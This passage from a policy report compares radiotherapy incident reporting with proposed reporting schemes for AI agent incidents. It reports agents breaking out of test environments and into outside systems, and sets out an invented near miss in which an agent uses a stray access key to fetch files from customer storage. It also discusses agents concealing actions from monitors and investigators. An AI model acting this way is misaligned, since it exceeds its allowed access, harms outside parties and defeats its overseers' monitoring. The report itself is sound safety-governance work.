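Individual staff are also easy to identify. One internal team at OpenAI saw the agents' message board in May, so a leak about it would have had few possible sources. An employer willing to check personal phones can narrow these down further.

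IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* summarises an earlier proposal to protect developers' reputations by removing their names from damaging information. Removing names might work for statistics, but rarely would for an account of one serious event.

Developers would do better with confidentiality, in which the recipient knows who reported and promises not to tell. Wei and Heim found that mandatory systems in other industries are usually confidential or open when companies do the reporting. A confidential recipient could also ask follow-up questions, which SAFRON's researchers could not do. It could publish information about a problem only after, say, three developers had reported something similar. Statistical agencies use rules like this to avoid revealing a single firm's figures. Several developers had breaches during security tests in 2026, so a recipient could have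 warned, without naming any of them, that supposedly offline tests were reaching the internet.

The drawback is that the first developer's report would stay unpublished until the third arrived. For an urgent hazard, the recipient could ask the first developer for permission to warn the others immediately. If the hazard is serious enough, the recipient should be able to warn them without permission, so developers could never be guaranteed complete secrecy.

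The Frontier Model Forum protects reporters through an agreement, signed by its members in March 2025, that lets recipients use shared information only for safety and security, such as improving their tests, safeguards and monitoring. Among six firms that know each other well, limiting use is more realistic than hiding names. The agreement does not bind journalists, regulators or victims, who have not signed it.

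### A legal shield

The American privilege for clinics' safety analyses is fair only if patients can learn the facts another way, and worthwhile only if lawsuits are what stops people from reporting. Some evidence supports the second condition. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery. But British clinics, which have no comparable privilege, report far more than American ones.

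AI companies have at least as much reason to worry. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, pointed out that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Nolan reported that by early October 2026 California's attorney general had already issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission had begun examining the safety practices of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

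Proposals for AI use the term "safe harbour" for several kinds of protection. Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI backed in April, would limit when people can sue developers over disasters, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. To qualify, a developer must publish safety reports and must not have acted intentionally or recklessly (Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026)). VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes a federal bill that would similarly limit developers' liability in return for openness. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has used the term for protecting outside researchers who test AI products.

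None of these three resembles the clinics' privilege, which withholds only one kind of evidence and still lets patients sue. The closest match is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Moran introduced in the U.S. House in June.

| | Patient safety Act of 2005 | AI Incident Reporting Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Voluntary, to a listed organisation | Compulsory within 7 days, to the Secretary of Commerce |
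| What the shield covers | Analyses and reports that a clinic prepares for the organisation | The report and anything the developer created solely to prepare it |
| Original records | No protection | No protection for evidence that others obtain independently |
| Criminal cases | A judge can admit the material in rare cases | The bill makes no exception |
| Regulators | Can demand anything the clinic owes them under other laws | Cannot use the information to regulate or penalise the developer, except to enforce the duty to report. Agencies can use it to respond to a danger |
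| Penalty for not reporting | None | Up to $2 million for each day |

The AI bill gives developers more protection than the clinics' law gives clinics, especially in criminal cases. But it bars the use of a report only in proceedings against the developer that submitted it, so a victim could apparently still use the report in a lawsuit against an evaluator such as Irregular. Agents' errors will also often cross borders, which clinics' errors rarely do, and American law cannot bind a foreign court, such as one in Australia, where an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal.

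Outsiders harmed by an agent are the most likely to lose out. A radiotherapy patient knows which clinic treated her and can ask for her treatment record. A company whose systems an agent entered may have traces of the intrusion, but the developer holds the agent's instructions, the log of its actions and any record of other copies doing the same thing. The bill lets a victim sue on information obtained independently of the report, but this helps little if the developer holds nearly all of that information. Courts could order the developer to hand over its original logs, but only if the victim knew whom to sue and the developer had kept the logs.

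Many people could be in this position. In the week of the dismissals, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misbehaviour by its agents, according to Nolan.

A fair version of the shield would protect only the developer's analysis. The law would require the developer to keep its logs for a fixed period, tell everyone affected what the agent did, and give them the relevant records on request. In the Medicare case, Services Australia would have received the dates, an account of the agent's actions and a list of the data it copied. OpenAI could have withheld its internal memo on why it took until August to notice. A developer that destroyed logs or hid an event from the victim would lose the protection.

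Developers may not need even this much protection. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their agents' break-ins without having a shield. They have been less forthcoming about their own staff's decisions, such as why OpenAI's warning signs from May were not escalated, and a shield would probably help most there. GovAI's proposed pilot is sensible because nobody yet knows how much more developers would disclose with a shield.

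### A recipient that does not punish

Britain's voluntary scheme depends on separate mandatory reporting. Because the inspectorates handle the serious cases, UKHSA can use every report it receives for learning without being accused of letting a dangerous clinic off. The scheme also depends on the profession's support. The Royal College of Radiologists and its partners designed it and still help oversee it.

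The state laws and the EU's AI Act are the beginnings of a mandatory stream for AI, although most of the events of 2026 did not meet their thresholds. AI has no established equivalent of UKHSA. Dixon and Frase (2024) made the case for a mixed system in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, before most of these laws existed. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary federal hub inspired partly by aviation's confidential reporting system. The table lists the bodies that might take on UKHSA's role for AI.

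| Possible recipient | Can it penalise developers? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | No | The developers are its members |
| NIST, with the NSA and CISA | NIST cannot | Developers may not trust the wider government |
| Department of Commerce, under the AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, for failing to report | It would be both confidant and enforcer |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | No | It runs risky tests of its own |
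| A listed private body, such as METR | No | It needs developers' cooperation to do its other work |

The Frontier Model Forum already has a working agreement for sharing information among its members, and it argues that voluntary sharing suits near misses better than mandatory reporting. But the agreement covers flaws in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities, with no obvious place for a badly configured test or a warning that staff ignored. The Forum reported that sharing had led to safety improvements at member firms but didn't describe any. Because it shares only among members, smaller developers outside the Forum and victims learn nothing from it. ROSIS, also the work of volunteers from the field, published its reports for everyone.

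The Forum also advises against designs in which voluntary sharing triggers a legal duty to report. That is reasonable for minor events, since developers would otherwise share less, but it should not let them avoid reporting serious ones. The British rule is better, because a clinic that tells UKHSA about a significant overdose must still notify the inspectorate.

For AI, NIST is the closest American equivalent to NASA in aviation reporting because it cannot fine developers. The October guidance, which NIST helped write, created voluntary channels for sharing control incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. But days earlier, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force had said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior Department of War official in charge of designing the process, according to Hoefer. Given these conflicting messages, a company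 may assume that anything it tells NIST will also reach the Force.

Aviation solved this problem with specific promises. NASA removes identifying details, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The FAA also involved the industry early in the design. Wei and Heim noted that some of the agency's other voluntary programmes partner with labour unions, which barely exist in AI. Radiotherapy has strong professional bodies to speak for staff, but AI engineers have no organisation of comparable standing. Any new AI scheme would have to give staff a say in some other way, such as seats on its steering group.

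The other candidates to receive reports have conflicts of interest. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, said in October that an Anthropic model had submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of the institute's tests, so it would sometimes have to report to itself. METR has acknowledged that concern about future access influenced how it drafted its Hugging Face analysis.

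In the United States, NIST is probably the best choice to receive voluntary reports, acting alone and under a law that stops other agencies from using the reports against the sender. The EU would need a body outside the AI Office, because that office enforces the EU's AI Act. Serious incidents would still go to regulators. The AI Incident Reporting Act offers one way to separate mandatory from voluntary reports. It would require reports of near misses only when something other than the developer's own safeguards, such as luck, prevented serious harm. Reports of events that the safeguards stopped, which radiotherapy calls good catches, would remain voluntary.

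Even a well-chosen recipient may get few reports. When NASA took on a similar scheme for railways, few companies joined, and some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. IAPS describes one possible remedy, in which developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. Few clinics could afford that, but the largest AI developers could. The deposit would have to be large, and somebody would have to judge good faith, which is difficult when only the developer can see the events.

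Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) notes that voluntary reports can also help the government write new standards. That would benefit the public, but developers who dislike regulation might see it as a penalty for reporting. A recipient could reduce this worry by promising to publish the lessons to everyone at the same time, so that regulators see no more than competitors do.

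### What deployers could adopt more easily

Deployers are organisations that use somebody else's AI model in their own products or work. They include hospitals, banks, shops and government offices, and there are far more of them than frontier developers. Their position is closer to a clinic's than a frontier developer's is, so more of the design of radiotherapy's reporting systems should transfer to them.

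Anonymity carries over most clearly. If a shop's AI agent refunds the wrong customers, a report that leaves out the shop's name could have come from any of thousands of businesses. The report can still name the model, the detail other users most need. The deployer also has less reason than the developer to protect the developer's reputation.

A promise not to punish reporters would also carry over well to deployers, because their incidents more often start with an employee's mistake, such as giving an agent access to the wrong folder or approving its plan without reading it, much as an oncologist might approve a plan made on an old scan. The employee fears blame as a radiotherapy planner does, and the same remedies apply.

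Deployers in the same industry could also send their reports to a shared recipient, as some already can. An American clinic that finds an error in an AI-drawn contour can report it to RO-ILS, and the legal shield covers the report. Most other industries would need a new law for that protection, and the case for it is weaker there because a harmed customer may have no equivalent of a treatment record to rely on.

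Deployers can say what an agent did in their systems but often not why, and they cannot tell whether the same fault has appeared at other companies. Their reports would have to reach the developer, but Wei and Heim found that some developers have no channel for users to report harm. Existing forms do not always record what went wrong. A shared recipient could collect deployers' reports, notice when several describe the same fault, and ask the developer about it without revealing which customers had complained.

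## Recording, analysing and sharing events: what carries over to AI

An organisation that collects incident reports can learn little from reports it cannot compare, even if everybody trusts it. Radiotherapy schemes make reports comparable by accepting minor events, coding them all in the same way and dividing the total by the amount of treatment given. They rely on staff to notice the events, and they publish what they learn. AI developers could copy some of these practices almost unchanged, but others depend on conditions that clinics have and AI companies lack.

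### Low thresholds

Radiotherapy clinics collect reports of harmless events because they are much more common than accidents. This is also true in hospitals generally, and Wei and Heim cite a study in which fewer than 1% of reported events caused major harm and 82% caused none. A low reporting threshold is worth the effort if staff recognise minor events, somebody has time to read the reports, and minor events can be used to learn about serious ones.

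An agent's blocked attempts show what it would have done without the barrier. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 102 safety evaluations and separated how often agents try a prohibited action from how often they succeed. In one evaluation, agents tried in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In another, they tried in 23 of 25 runs (92%) and succeeded in 3 (12%). The agents in the second evaluation tried at least as often but met stronger barriers, so counting only successes would make them look better behaved.

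Public records contain few near misses involving AI agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public records of events involving agents. Of the 92 failures not provoked by an attacker, 87 had real consequences for somebody. In British radiotherapy, by contrast, good catches and other non-conformances make up more than half of all reports. Near misses with agents are presumably common too, but they stay inside companies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses.

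The main argument against a low threshold is the number of reports it would produce. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the law at first require reports of only a few severe types of event and leave the rest to voluntary reporting. They point out that the Sentinel Initiative, a US drug-safety programme, started with narrow criteria and widened them as its systems matured.

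That is good advice for a legal duty, but a company can set its own threshold much lower, because software can record every blocked attempt with little effort. Staff time is more limited, so a developer could count all blocked attempts automatically and ask staff to write up only those that got past at least one safeguard or that only luck stopped. Similarly, the RO-ILS council reads errors that arose early and that staff caught late.

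### A minimal event record

Shared codes let radiotherapy analysts see where errors begin and which checks catch them. The codes work because nearly every clinic scans, plans, checks and treats in the same order. AI developers have no agreed process map, but they do follow common steps when working with agents: they design a task, set up the environment, grant access, run the agent and monitor it.

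AI records most often lack the information that proved most useful in radiotherapy, which is how safeguards performed. Kumar and colleagues left this out of their analysis because too few sources described it. Only 11 of the 102 evaluations that Bouke audited clearly recorded blocked attempts separately from successful ones. Incident reports have the same gap because companies usually write them after an attempt has succeeded and leave out the earlier attempts that failed.

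An invented near miss shows what a short record could hold. A developer asks an agent to repair a program inside a closed test environment. The agent finds that a file it needs is missing. Instead of reporting this, it searches the environment, finds an access key an engineer left in a settings file, and tries to use it to fetch the missing file from a customer's online storage. The network refuses the connection because the address is not on the approved list. A monitor alerts staff, who stop the run.

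Severity here runs from 0 to 4. A 0 means no effect, a 1 means an effect only inside the company, a 2 means contact with an outsider that did no damage, a 3 means exposure of private data or disruption of somebody's service, and a 4 means injury or damage that nobody can undo. On this scale, the false tip to Philadelphia police would be a 2 and the Hugging Face intrusion would be a 3.

| Field | Entry | Reason |
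|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0 | The agent reached nothing outside the test |
| Potential severity | 3 | The key would have opened a customer's private files |
| Where it arose | Environment set-up | An engineer left a working key where the agent could read it |
| Safeguards it passed | Instructions to stay inside the environment (ignored) and a scan for stray keys (not run) | Staff need to know whether a check failed or nobody did it |
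| Safeguard that caught it | List of approved network addresses | It blocked the connection before the monitor raised an alert |
| Causes | Missing file, stray key, and an agent that kept going when it was stuck | Each made the event more likely |

Bouke also examined 22 public incidents. In 19, an environment that should have been closed had open internet access. In six, the agent could not complete its task within its limits, and in 13 it carried on instead of stopping or asking for help. A list of AI incident causes that left out these three would repeat the mistake of the North American list, which had no entry for linac failure.

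Potential severity is the hardest field to fill in, as it is in radiotherapy. AI developers can estimate it by rerunning the scenario many times in a sealed copy with one safeguard removed, whereas a clinic can't treat a patient again to see what a missed check would have done. In one of the studies that Bouke reviewed, researchers did something similar with high-risk scenarios. The agent overstepped in 62% of runs, and in none once they restored its original limits.

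Coders would still disagree about some entries. One might say the invented event began with the missing file, not the stray key. UKHSA corrects almost a fifth of British clinics' coded reports, and AI developers should expect a higher share at first. Even dates need definitions. Sidhu and colleagues noted that the European Commission's template asks for an incident's "end date" without defining it, so a developer could enter the day it fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. The record should also give the model's version, the date of the event and the date the developer learned of it.

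### A denominator

UKHSA calculates a rate of 6.4 reports per 1,000 attendances. This works because an attendance is much the same at every clinic, and clinics already record attendances for other purposes. AI has no equivalent unit. Bouke found 17 units of activity in the 102 evaluations, from a single use of a tool to a minute of elapsed time. Kumar and colleagues warned that nobody can calculate failure rates from their registry because it has no count of the agents in use.

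| Unit | Advantage | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | Customers and developers both understand it | A task may last seconds or days, and a developer can split one into many |
| Agent hours | Allows for long tasks | A faster agent does more in an hour, and time spent waiting counts too |
| Test runs | Easy to count during development | A hacking test is far riskier than a spelling test, and the unit leaves out customers' use |

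The choice can reverse a comparison. The figures below are invented, since no developer named here has published its own.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents and near misses | 50 | 40 |
| Agent tasks | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Average length of a task | 6 minutes | 8 hours |
| Agent hours | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Events per million tasks | 25 | 400 |
| Events per 100,000 agent hours | 25 | 5 |

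Developer B looks 16 times as dangerous as developer A per task, but developer A looks five times as dangerous as developer B per hour. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because developer B's agents work longer on each task and so have more chances to go wrong.

A formula from Bouke's paper shows how much the chance of a breakout depends on the length of a task. Suppose that on each try an agent has a chance *e* of breaking out and a total chance *h* of ending the task, whether by breaking out, finishing or giving up. If those chances stay constant, the chance that it breaks out within *K* tries is (*e*/*h*) × (1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*). With *e* at 0.1% and *h* at 1%, an agent allowed 10 tries breaks out in about 1% of tasks, and one allowed 100 tries does so in about 6.3%. Breakout rates per task will therefore rise as developers give agents longer tasks, even if the agents are no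 more likely to break out on each try.

Agent hours are the best single choice because they allow for this, but a developer should also publish the number of tasks, and should separate testing from customers' use. Of Bouke's 22 incidents, 12 happened in evaluations and one in ordinary deployment, so a combined rate would fall whenever a product became popular, even if testing were as risky as before. Any rate would also be hard to interpret, as radiotherapy's counts are, because it depends on how many events the developer finds as well as how many occur.

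### Finding events in logs

Radiotherapy schemes miss events that staff do not notice or do not write down. Recording events is the part of these schemes that AI developers can improve on most, because software can scan the logs of an agent's actions without relying on anyone's memory, spare time or courage.

Automated monitors still miss many incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of incidents and monitors detected the rest. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors raised and 6.6% of those that people raised. The study covered faults in commercial cloud services, not misbehaving agents, and monitors have probably improved since. But an agent's misbehaviour is often harder to define than a service outage.

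A monitor also finds mainly what its designers thought to look for. Bouke describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried to abandon a task during a test. The command for doing so was misconfigured and did not work, and the model tried to give up seven more times. A broken stop command is a failed safety barrier, but a monitor that searches for agents exceeding their limits could easily miss an agent that is trying to stop.

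Agents may also hide what they do. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for success, gives them an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. A radiotherapy planner might keep quiet about a mistake, but the linac's record would remain. AI developers likewise need logs from systems that the agent cannot edit, rather than the agent's own account of its work.

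A developer can measure how much its monitors miss by planting events. Suppose it hides 200 staged attempts in its logs and the monitor flags 150 of them, or 75%. If the monitor also finds 300 real events, the true number is about 400. Staged attempts are probably easier to spot than ones nobody imagined, so 400 may be too low. NIST, NSA and CISA already recommend that developers validate their monitors. Publishing the detection rate as well would make the totals much easier to interpret.

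Scanning logs does not solve underreporting, because a company still decides which events to report. A developer might confirm 300 events and report 20. An outside auditor could test for this by drawing a random sample of confirmed alerts and checking how many the company had reported. That would take less work than searching patients' charts for errors, but the logs contain users' data. Sidhu and colleagues pointed out that attackers can sometimes identify people in anonymised data, so auditors would probably have to work inside the company.

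None of this helps with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers see no logs, as Matias and Zhang noted. Reporting on those models depends on the organisations that use them, much as radiotherapy reporting depends on clinics.

### Sharing lessons between rivals

British clinics lose little by describing their mistakes to each other, and UKHSA can publish the lessons without harming anyone's business. But AI developers compete for customers, and US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrict competition.

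A lawsuit in September 2026 made that risk more concrete. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of other subscribers. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so made the subscriptions less valuable. They date most of the coordination to 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

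The suit concerns the pace of development, not the exchange of incident reports. Unlike an agreement to slow down, a description of how an agent escaped a test does not limit what customers can buy. Still, public remarks were enough to prompt the suit, so company lawyers may now be wary of any meeting between rivals about safety.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the work need not wait for one. A waiver looks unlikely, but incident sharing may not need one. The Trump administration called the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about coordinated slowdowns opposed an exemption, but many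 wanted guidance from the authorities. One suggestion was the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it expects to challenge a plan. One expert also warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards.

Developers could therefore ask for a letter that covers only incident sharing. A specific plan would help, because a senior US official has said that enforcers need to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are also updating their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026). A paragraph on incident reports in the new guidelines would reassure more companies than a letter to one group.

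Under antitrust law, the safest design avoids agreements between rivals. Each developer would send its reports to an independent recipient, which would remove release dates, prices and product plans, then publish the lessons for everyone. The Frontier Model Forum has set up legal arrangements to comply with that law, but shares information only among its members.

Developers can often share the useful part of a report without revealing commercial secrets. A developer could describe the invented near miss without revealing anything about how it trains its model, and other companies would learn to scan for stray keys and to give agents a way to report that they are stuck. Outsiders can also use published figures to find things that the developer did not state. From OpenAI's figures on the Hugging Face tests, Bouke calculated that agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a never-solved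 task on their message board as a solved one, which is strong evidence that impossible tasks contributed to the problem.

The recipient of a report should delay publishing details that would help an attacker. It could first warn the organisations at risk, then publish the technical account after they had fixed the weakness. Gailmard and colleagues describe a US government pilot that warned more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems and led to fixes for more than 3 million of those weaknesses. Radiotherapy's databases have no comparable count of what readers fixed.

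An agent's tendency to misbehave is harder to fix than a software flaw because it appears only in some runs. Developers could at least publish the test scenario, with the dangerous parts removed, so that others can run it on their own models and report the results. The recipient of those results would then have evidence that other organisations acted on a report, which UKHSA rarely gets.

### Where the comparison breaks down

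AI models change within months. UKHSA can compare reports from 2021 with reports from 2025 because the treatment process stayed broadly the same, but a developer may replace a model before an annual analysis of its failures appears. Codes can also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues pointed out that a taxonomy based on the technology in use before the transformer, the design behind current language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Codes for steps and safeguards should last longer, because new models still need network limits, access keys and monitors. But the recipient of the reports would have to publish within weeks and review the codes often, and readers could infer little about a new model from its predecessor's low incident rate.

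One flaw in an AI model can also reach every user at once, because many copies of the model may be working at the same time. Most radiotherapy errors affect one patient, although a planning fault can affect many, as it did at the British centre that underdosed more than 1,000 people. If each AI agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking out, the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents would do so would be about 70% (1 − 0.999^1200), assuming they fail independently. Copies of one model on similar tasks may instead fail together, in which case break-outs would be rarer but could involve hundreds of agents at a time.

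A developer should therefore file one record per flaw, stating how many runs and organisations it affected, whereas UKHSA asks for one report per patient. Otherwise reports of a single flaw could swamp the database. Speed also matters more than in radiotherapy, because a flaw in a model does more damage each day it goes unfixed. However, a developer can correct a model for all its customers at once, whereas each clinic has to rewrite its own procedures. Users of downloaded open-weight models would not receive the correction automatically.

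The most serious difference is that rare catastrophes may not share causes with common near misses. Radiotherapy has only limited evidence that they do, and AI has had no catastrophe to test this against. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) focuses on scenarios in which regaining control of an AI system is extremely costly or impossible, and argues that these need different treatment from lesser incidents. Most known incidents involved agents that pursued a task too persistently in poorly sealed environments. A more capable system that deliberately hid its intentions might cause no near misses until it acted, so a fall in reports could mean that agents had become either safer or better at concealment.

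Near misses still help developers check barriers, because a dangerous system would have to get past many of the same network limits and monitors as a merely persistent one. They are much weaker evidence of what a dangerous system would try. Developers need to study this separately, by building simulations that give a model both a reason and an opportunity to deceive them, and by rehearsing how they would shut it down. Developers also cannot count on learning from a first catastrophe, as radiotherapy did from Glasgow and New York, because they may be unable to regain control afterwards.
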